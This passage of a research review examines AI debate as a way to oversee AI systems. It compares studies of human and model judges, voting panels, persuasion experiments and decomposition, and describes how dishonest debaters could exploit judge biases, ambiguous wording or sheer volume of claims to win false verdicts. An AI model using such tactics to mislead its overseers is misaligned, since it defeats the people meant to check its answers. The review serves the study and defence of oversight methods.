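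This result fits the first study, in which snippets helped and arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had both snippets and arguments with judges who had only snippets, whereas Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had neither. Much of the 28-point gain may therefore come from the quotations alone. Neither of the later studies could test this, because neither had a group of judges who saw only the quotations.

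Who selects the quotations matters more than how much is quoted. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debates. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still avoid the passage that would reveal the correct answer, while an opposing debater has a reason to find it.

The results with GPT-4 and with the lower-rated models suggest that debater skill affects the size of the benefit. Skill is a weaker explanation for the results of the first two studies, whose writers were experienced and had a financial reason to be persuasive. But these writers had much less space. A 500-character argument is shorter than a single turn in the human debates, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

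The most convincing explanation is that the first judges could search the story themselves. With only the passage and 90 seconds, they got between 63% and 70% of the questions right, so the arguments had less room to improve their accuracy. Judges who distrusted the arguments could also ignore them and look for the answer. When the story was hidden, judges had little except the debate to base their decision on. Michael and colleagues also give this as a likely reason for the difference.

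Access to the story doesn't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Judges who had the passage, snippets and arguments were less accurate than the later judges, who saw only a few quoted lines. The earlier judges may have had too little time to use what they were given, or the later debates may have contained better evidence. The questions also differed, and Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the accuracy figures directly. Still, the studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Quotations chosen by two opponents help judges who cannot consult the source, but it is uncertain how much the arguments add for human judges.

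### What a hidden text measures

In a hidden-text study, the judge is able to understand the evidence but is not shown it. These studies therefore measure whether a scheme gets the right evidence to the judge, and are a poor test of whether the judge could evaluate a difficult chain of reasoning. Khan and colleagues saw this limit in their preliminary tests, where debate generally did not help when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

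Showing the judge relevant evidence is useful in itself. The manager in the earlier example, with thousands of unread documents, would benefit from an opponent who looked for the passage the first adviser had left out. But the debaters in these studies only had to search a short story, which they could read in full. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work when the relevant evidence is spread across a scientific literature.

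Some knowledge also cannot be quoted. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, learned from so many cases that the expert may be unable to explain it briefly. Even with short stories, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study. If an AI system bases a medical diagnosis on a faint pattern across a million patient records, the judge cannot confirm a correct diagnosis from any single record, and an opponent may have no decisive line to quote against a wrong one.

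## Does debate correct judges who start from a false belief, and do groups do better?

The judges in the hidden-text studies had never read the stories, so they started without an opinion. Someone asked to judge a claim about vaccines or nuclear fusion often has one already. That opinion may already be right, in which case a correct verdict doesn't show that the debate helped. It can also bias how the judge weighs the arguments, because people tend to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Two studies therefore asked people for a verdict before and after the exchange.

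### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States as judges through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two opposing debaters or as a lone consultant, and judges could ask questions. The researchers gave GPT-4o web pages to cite for both sides, including misinformation for the false side.

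| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that debate's benefit was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures are debate's leads over consultancy, and the lead among sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups from before to after the debate. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

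The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the others. Someone with a false general outlook can still be right about a specific claim. For example, a person who distrusts masks may well be right that cloth ones filter poorly. The study shows that debate helped people on both sides of a dispute, but it doesn't quite show that debate corrected misinformed people.

The comparison with consultancy is also weakened because the debates had more practised and probably better judges, which may account for part of debate's ten-point lead. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges did not know much more about the claims, since initial answers in debates and consultancies were about equally accurate, but they may have been better at weighing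 arguments.

### Little-known science

For their study of less familiar subjects, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. The false specific statement fits the false general one, and about two-thirds of participants gave a pair of answers that matched in this way.

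Most participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and answered again. The others questioned a single consultant. One group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether the benefit carried over. Two more groups later discussed the debate, and the table gives their accuracy before they did.

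| What participants did | People | Before | After | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Read a debate, later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate, later discussed it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
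| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |

These groups add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the 507 reported for the study as a whole.

The main result, a rise in the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, is less secure than its p-value suggests. Guessing again at random would be expected to raise their accuracy to 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain. The individual answers rule out the possibility that all the judges did this. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right beforehand, and only 4 of those switched to the wrong answer, compared with about 19 expected from random guessing.

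A milder explanation, that some judges kept their first answer and the rest guessed again, is harder to dismiss. More judges were wrong than right at the start (54 against 38), so about 59% of the switches would lead to the right answer by chance. In fact, 19 of the 23 switches did. Under this assumption, a split at least that favourable would occur about 1.4% of the time. But the study's correction for multiple tests raised its own p-values roughly tenfold, and a similar correction here would leave the result well short of significance.

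The final accuracy is also close to chance. These judges got 53 of 92 questions right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The comparison with consultancy is inconclusive because the two groups began ten points apart. Their final accuracies differ by nine points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

Combining the first group with the two discussion groups gives better evidence than the headline result. This is possible because members of the discussion groups also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Of the 324 people in all three groups, 157 were right before the debate (48.5%) and 190 afterwards (58.6%). Because they began close to 50%, switching to guesses would barely have raised their score, and guessing would produce 190 or more right answers only about once in a thousand experiments. Nobody planned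 this combined comparison, and the gain varied from 4 to 16 points between groups. Still, it supports the view that debate helped, by roughly ten points, although about two in five judges still had the wrong answer afterwards.

The evidence that this benefit transfers to related questions is much weaker. After reading about American aviation policy, for example, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants got 58.4% of such questions right. Because this is almost the same as the 57.6% for the question debated, Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer. But the 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (the p-value was 1.0 after correction and would be about 0.14 without it). The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which includes a complete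 loss of the benefit. The questions asked after the debate were also different from those asked before it, and may have been easier.

Some of the statements are also debatable. One of the general statements treated as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A well-informed person might reject it, since printing tissue is far from printing a working kidney, and would then count as having a false belief.

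### Correcting the wrong and misleading the right

The published percentages are detailed enough to show how many judges each scheme corrected and how many it misled. The table counts verdicts, and its third row combines the three groups of debate readers described above.

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
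| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Little-known science, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did in either study, but it misled far fewer of the judges who had been right.

This makes sense given what the judges heard. When a consultant argued for the truth to a mistaken judge, the judge heard no defence of the mistake. In the COVID-19 study, such consultants corrected 62 of 83 mistaken verdicts. Consultants who argued for a falsehood to a judge who was right overturned 71 of 140 correct verdicts. In a debate, every judge hears a defence of what they already believe. This helps judges who are right resist a persuasive liar, but it also gives mistaken judges reasons to keep their view.

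In the main debate group of Carro and colleagues, debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers both among judges with a false general belief (13 of 36) and among the others (6 of 18). Because more of the misinformed judges started with a wrong answer, their accuracy rose more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% for the others. The misinformed judges still ended below 50%, and neither group's gain was significant by itself.

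Rahman and colleagues found that debates corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence (at most 40 out of 100), but only a third of those given with a confidence of 70 or more. Consultancy corrected 42% of these high-confidence errors, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. In the study of little-known science, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence (as a fraction) and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to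 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after a consultancy a supervisor would have done better to assume each verdict had a 50% chance of being right than to trust the judge's stated confidence.

Judges' confidence after a debate is somewhat more useful. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right, but keeping only these meant discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

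### Models given false beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges. The models could already answer most of the questions, so the researchers also told them to judge as if they held a general belief that was either true or false.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
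| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

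When model judges were not assigned a belief, debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and significantly reduced it only for Gemma, the smallest model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after debates, though not significantly (p = .068), and it fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies (p = .041). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why debate helped people but mostly didn't help models that already had the facts.

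When models were assigned a false belief, debate moved Gemini 2.5 Pro towards the truth but pushed GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 further into the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also allowed them to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have been unpersuaded, or it may just have been following the first instruction. People who hold false beliefs have no such instruction, so these trials are weak evidence about how debate would affect them.

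The smaller models were also biased towards whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. This bias explains much of Gemma's apparent failure to learn from debates.

Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o imitate their participants by giving it each person's age, politics, religion and views on COVID-19. The debaters could also see these profiles. After a debate, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of the claims correctly with a profile and 69.8% without one, while the participants themselves judged 70.1% correctly. But with a profile, GPT-4o reached the same verdict as the person it was imitating only 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than without one (67.9%).

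### Why a majority can be wiser than its members

If single judges are right only 58% of the time after a debate, one remedy is to have several judges vote. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions under which voting should help.

Suppose that seven judges vote, each is right with probability p, and none of their errors are connected. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(7,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7−k), where C(7,k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of seven. The majority is right if at least four are, so its accuracy is the sum of these terms for k = 4, 5, 6 and 7. For p = 0.576, the accuracy of the main debate group, the sum is

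0.294 + 0.239 + 0.108 + 0.021 = 0.662.

For p = 0.413, the same group's accuracy before the debate, it is only 0.315.

| Number of independent judges | Each right 57.6% of the time | Each right 41.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 37.1% |
| 7 | 66.2% | 31.5% |
| 101 | about 94% | about 4% |

To see why 50% is the dividing line, start with an odd number of judges, 2m + 1, and add two more. The new votes can change the outcome only if the old majority was a single vote and both newcomers oppose it. A majority that was wrong by one vote becomes right with probability C(2m+1, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(m+1) × p². A majority that was right by one vote becomes wrong with probability C(2m+1, m) × p^(m+1) × (1 − p)^m × (1 − p)². Subtracting the second from the first gives the net gain in accuracy:

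C(2m+1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on whether p is above one half. If p is above one half, each added pair of judges makes the majority more reliable, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, each added pair makes it less reliable, and its accuracy approaches zero.

A debate that raises judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% would therefore help a panel far more than a single judge, with a gain of 35 points for seven independent judges compared with 16 for one. Under the theorem, the panel's accuracy also depends heavily on the few points by which each judge beats chance, and a sample of 92 people is too small to establish that margin with much certainty.

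### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues simulated group votes after the experiment by sorting 216 of the judges who had read debates into 72 groups of three, with all three having read the same debate. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so one judge at 90 can outvote two at 40. Accuracy under this rule rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges. Both increases had a corrected p-value of .028.

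These figures are weaker evidence for voting than they appear. Most of the rise comes from the debate, since the groups are compared with their own votes beforehand and consist of the same people whose individual gains appear above. The benefit of voting is the difference in accuracy between a group and one of its members after the debate. Individual accuracy was 58.6% in the pool from which the researchers formed the groups. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, very close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence added two correct groups out of 72, the same advantage it had before the debate.

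After the debate, the majority was right in 41.7% of the groups where most members shared a false general belief, compared with 83.3% of the other groups. The theorem predicts this kind of gap, because a vote strengthens whichever answer most members favour.

Discussion did not help the judges. In one arm, two to four people discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, as six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another arm, each person chatted with two language models, one arguing for each statement, without being told that these were models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain of three people out of 105.

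### When judges make the same mistakes

Condorcet's result requires judges to make errors independently. Judges of the same debate are unlikely to do so, because they read the same words and an argument that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

A made-up case shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 60% of debates the honest side argues well and each judge has an 80% chance of being right, while in the other 40% the liar argues well and each judge has only a 24% chance. The average is still 57.6%. A majority of seven would be right in 96.7% of the first kind of debate and 6.2% of the second, or 60.5% overall, instead of the 66.2% computed above. Adding more judges would never raise accuracy much past 60%, because most judges would be right in only 60% of debates.

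Shared errors can even make a panel worse than one person. For example, the honest side might argue well in only 40% of debates, winning over 90% of judges in those and 36% in the rest. A single judge would again be right 57.6% of the time on average, but a majority of seven would be right only 53% of the time. A large panel therefore does little to protect against a debater who has found an argument that works on most people.

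Panels of language models illustrate the problem because copies of one model share its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues built panels of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true general belief and the others a false one. When three judges voted after a debate, the majority was right 95.5% of the time if most of them held the true belief and 12.1% if most held the false one. Overall accuracy was 53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

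Discussion mostly made the copies conform to the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, versus 8.2% for judges in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges switched to the majority's answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022).

In panels of three without a consensus rule, minority judges with the true belief also abandoned a correct answer more often than those with the false belief abandoned a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% of the time), even though they had been more confident. The difference was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive when both sides are otherwise equal, which would be a problem for debate, but they acknowledge that the false belief may simply have taken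 a stronger hold on the models. The human discussions produced six good switches and seven bad ones, so they show no clear tendency either way.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five different models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), whereas the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the models and the profiles varied together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The researchers also did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, which would come closest to Condorcet's independent judges.

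## Can a debater win by exploiting the judge's biases?

Voting corrects scattered mistakes, but not a bias that most judges share. Training rewards a debater for winning verdicts, so the debater may learn to exploit such a bias if judges don't notice. Irving and Askell tried to specify when this would happen with their conjecture that debate amplifies the judge.

### What the amplifier conjecture predicts

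Irving and Askell suggest that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they call this only an intuition and mention two ways it could fail. A very wide range of ability may separate the judges debate helps from those it harms. The threshold may also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

To test the conjecture, experimenters would measure how well people weigh arguments, then have them judge debates between skilled debaters. If the conjecture is right, the better judges will become more accurate and the worse ones less accurate, and both effects will grow as the debaters improve. If weak judges gained as much as strong ones, that would be evidence against it. Experimenters could also test a single bias, for instance by checking whether a debate narrows or widens the gap in responses between the two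 groups of names in the résumé experiment.

There is little evidence so far. Carro and colleagues' results for model judges only partly fit the conjecture. The three smallest models lost accuracy after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, also seemed to get worse.

### Four ways to sway a judge

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater gains by arguing in a style that exploits a known bias. They used language models to generate debates about four mysteries, including a missing quarterback and a stolen diamond necklace. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side set out some facts, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal. Debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones, and the judges read only the debate.

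Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates across all the stories. In each altered debate, one side used one of four techniques in its argument and rebuttal. That side accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater, in points | 95% interval | Judges who identified both the side and the technique |
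|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from its opening and weighed later evidence against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 8.1% |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 7.9% |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 8.0% |
| Length | Added another reason, with facts to support it | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 20.8% |

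The researchers recruited 400 people from 35 countries through Prolific, and each person judged one debate. They offered a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. They later excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading too fast, which left 369.

On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). No single technique had a significant effect, and the estimates are too imprecise to say which worked best.

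Judges chose Side A, which always spoke first, 66.9% of the time when it used a technique and 49.7% of the time when Side B did. The average gain from using a technique is half of this 17.2-point gap. But judges chose Side A even more often in ordinary debates (70.8%). If these figures are taken literally, the techniques helped only Side B, the second speaker. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this may be chance, but it makes the techniques' benefit over an ordinary argument less certain.

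The techniques did not reduce accuracy overall. Judges were right in 37 of the 72 ordinary debates and 153 of the 297 altered ones, about 51% of each, because the techniques supported the truth as often as the falsehood. The published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the side accusing the culprit used a technique and about 43% when the other side did. Training would therefore reward both honest and dishonest debaters for using these techniques. Even the ordinary debates were hardly informative, since 51% is about what guessing would give.

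### How much does the shift prove?

The most serious limit is that the opponent could not respond to the technique. The researchers altered one side's turns but kept the other side's exactly as they were in the ordinary debate. An opponent whose claim was distorted could not point out the distortion, although debate is supposed to work by giving opponents that chance. The study shows that judges often fail to discount these techniques by themselves, but it did not test how well the techniques would work against an opponent that could expose them or use them too.

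The researchers also screened the altered debates with six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the altered side, compared with its verdict on the ordinary debate, and no model's verdict moved away. Otherwise, they generated the debate again. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical attempt at these techniques. But a trained debater might have a larger effect, because training also selects for techniques that work, over many more attempts.

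The result for length is also hard to interpret as a bias. The longer arguments contained an additional relevant reason and more facts from the story, and a judge who cannot read the story should take new evidence into account. Lengthening the arguments produced the largest estimated shift, so part of the average shift may reflect reasonable judgement.

With only four stories, we can't be sure that the effect would carry over to others. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 accounts for chance in which people took part, but not in which stories were chosen. The small number of stories also makes it hard to interpret the finding that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side spoke first only in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on those stories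 but 51% and 29% on the other two. Judges may have done better when the truthful side spoke first only because those two mysteries were easier.

The experiment does not test the amplifier conjecture. Nobody judged the cases without a debate or heard the same techniques from a single adviser, so we can't tell whether having an opponent strengthened or weakened the bias.

### How persuasive are current models?

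Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current models can change people's views when the models are simply trying to persuade. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

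The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen online workers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After coaching, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, not significantly more than before.

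The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims also had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

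The evidence that claims cause the persuasion is indirect, because the restriction changed length and speed together and the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

The policy questions had no correct answer and nobody argued against the persuader, so the study doesn't show that debate fails. It does suggest that experiments with human debaters, even exceptionally good ones, understate how persuasive an AI debater can be. It also points to a weakness that an opponent may not fix. If a liar makes 37 claims, an honest debater with the same number of words may not have room to answer them all. Most of the debates described so far had strict word limits, so their results may not hold for debates without them.

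Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to reduce the problem for training, which uses the verdict a judge gives straight after the debate.

### Rules that tolerate some mistakes

If judges will always have some biases, debate rules could prevent a few errors from deciding the result. Suppose Alice claims a bridge is safe and Bob tries to refute her. The dispute comes down to small questions that a judge can answer, such as whether a photograph of a joint shows a crack. Suppose also that a thousand such questions could arise and the judge would get at most ten wrong, but nobody running the debate knows which ones.

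If a debate used five of these questions at random, it would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one that the judge gets wrong. But if a dishonest Alice can predict that the judge will mistake a crack in a particular joint for a scratch, she will build her case on that joint instead of choosing at random.

One solution is to let Bob replace the judge's answers to as many as ten of the thousand questions. If the bridge is unsafe, Bob can correct every answer the judge would get wrong. Alice then has to win using only correct answers, which she cannot do if the debate is otherwise sound.

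The drawback is that a dishonest Bob can also replace correct answers. If Alice's case depends on five joints all being sound, Bob can defeat her by changing one answer, even if the bridge is safe. Suppose instead that the bridge passed 50 separate load tests and 30 passes are enough to show it is safe. Even if the judge misreads ten results and Bob changes ten others, 30 passes remain and Alice wins. A true claim can therefore win only if its support does not depend on a small set of answers.

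Bob has to know where the judge goes wrong, and the full guarantee assumes debaters of unlimited ability. The rules also have to enforce Bob's limit. One way would be to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it which answers it would replace in a random sample of questions. Restoring the copy before each question would prevent it from adjusting its choices as it went. But the copy would have to choose before seeing how the debate developed, which might be too hard.

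The rule's protection also depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. If it refers to the questions people ordinarily meet, trained debaters might steer the debate towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of those. Judges could be wrong about nearly all of these strange questions, and Bob could replace every answer to them, so Alice could not win even with a true claim. Narrow disputes have the same problem, because if only five of the thousand questions concern this bridge, Bob can replace all five answers. If the 1% refers instead to the questions that debates reach, the rule protects us only if judges are right about 99% of questions that a liar helped to choose.

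Developers also can't directly measure the error rate on questions whose true answers are unknown, which are the questions debate is meant for. They could give a sample of these questions to larger teams of experts with more time, then count how often ordinary judges disagree with them. This would reveal mistakes that more effort can fix, but not biases that the experts share. Developers could also increase Bob's allowance until honest debaters can no longer make useful arguments, then reduce it slightly. That would give the largest safety margin that keeps debate useful, but the judges' true error rate might still be higher than the allowance.

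The judges of the detective debates were wrong about half the time, too often for any such rule to work. The approach depends on reducing disputes to questions that people nearly always answer correctly.

### Choosing and training better judges

Developers could also use better judges. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", inspired by the superforecasters, who were the most accurate amateurs in Tetlock's forecasting project. Superforecasters kept their advantage for years, whereas lucky forecasters would have drifted back towards the average. Their skill came partly from methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice and teamwork. Even brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy one to two years later.

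Researchers have often selected judges, but these studies provide little evidence that selection works. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues had the rejected people judge the same debates. Choosing judges who agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues did, may also favour people with the same bias. In Michael and colleagues' study, two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, but luck may explain some of this. If each judged 18, someone with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, so we might expect nearly one perfect record by chance in a group of 19 people.

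A proper test would select judges on one set of debates and then measure their accuracy on new ones. The new debates should cover other subjects, because Irving and Askell doubt that we can trust judges with unfamiliar questions if their ability doesn't carry over. The debates should also include better liars, since someone good at spotting clumsy lies may have no advantage against skilful ones. Subject expertise is not a safe substitute for this test. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

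In the detective study, no measure of self-reported expertise predicted better verdicts. People who said they were very familiar with mysteries were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity. Confidence did not help identify good judges either. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the side using a technique. AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to raters who are confident or well calibrated, and these results are some evidence against weighting by confidence.

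The same study gives little support for teaching judges to recognise the techniques. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate were just as likely to follow it. About 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no more accurate (52% against 51%). We would expect this if honest debaters use the techniques as often as dishonest ones, because judges who distrust the style then reject true arguments as well as false ones. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

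Another idea is to teach judges what evidence to look for. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But this difference came from one story. In the necklace case, high heels had left marks in the carpet, and judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, against 25% for the others. In the quarterback case, judges who relied on it did worse than the others (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories almost nobody mentioned it. Advice to focus on physical evidence would have helped in the necklace case but might have misled judges in other cases.

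Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, borrowing checklists and scoring guides from courts and competitive debating. Before giving a verdict, a judge might have to rate each side's evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. Practice with feedback may also need to be more intensive than just revealing the right answers, since Bowman and colleagues' participants learned the answer after every question and barely improved.

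### Restricting what debaters may say

Rules for debaters could remove some opportunities to exploit judges. Irving and Askell suggest finding out which styles people judge most accurately and requiring AI debaters to use them. People might judge calm, factual statements more accurately than emotional ones, but Irving and Askell warn that the opposite could be true.

A word limit is the easiest rule to enforce, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it would make AI debaters less persuasive. But it would restrict honest debaters too. A useful restriction has to weaken false arguments more than true ones, and their experiment could not test whether a word limit does this because its questions had no right answers. Short debates can also be manipulative. Judging by the reading timers, each debate in the detective study was only about 600 to 800 words in total, and the rules already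 banned invented facts.

Stricter rules could limit debaters to evidence the judge can check. Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote from the story. But this restriction works only when the source contains a passage that settles the question and the judge can understand it without explanation.

Rules can also target a particular trick. AISI notes that in earlier human experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, then changing what they claimed to have meant when an opponent challenged them. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. This is easy with an AI system, but people can't return to an earlier state of mind, so experiments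 with human debaters can only approximate it.

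## Can a hard question be judged in parts?

Debate rules that tolerate errors depend on small questions that judges can answer reliably. Decomposition might supply these by splitting a hard question into parts that are easier to check, each judged separately.

### Splitting and recombining

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of writing a report on ways to limit climate change. One part of the job is to list the most promising measures, and that part splits into questions such as "How effective is reducing food waste?" The splitting continues until each question is small enough for one person to answer. In the strictest version, each person sees only their own question. Someone else uses their answers to answer the question one level up, and so on until the original question is answered. The questions form a tree, with the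 original question at the root and the smallest ones at the leaves.

Two proposals for training AI systems use the same idea. In iterated amplification, as the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. They then train another to imitate a person who can hand parts of a problem to the first model, and repeat the process. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate a harder one, and developers use those evaluations to train the next model.

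Both proposals assume that hard questions can be split into parts that people can judge separately, and that the combined answer will be right. Ought tested this assumption with people, without using machine learning.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

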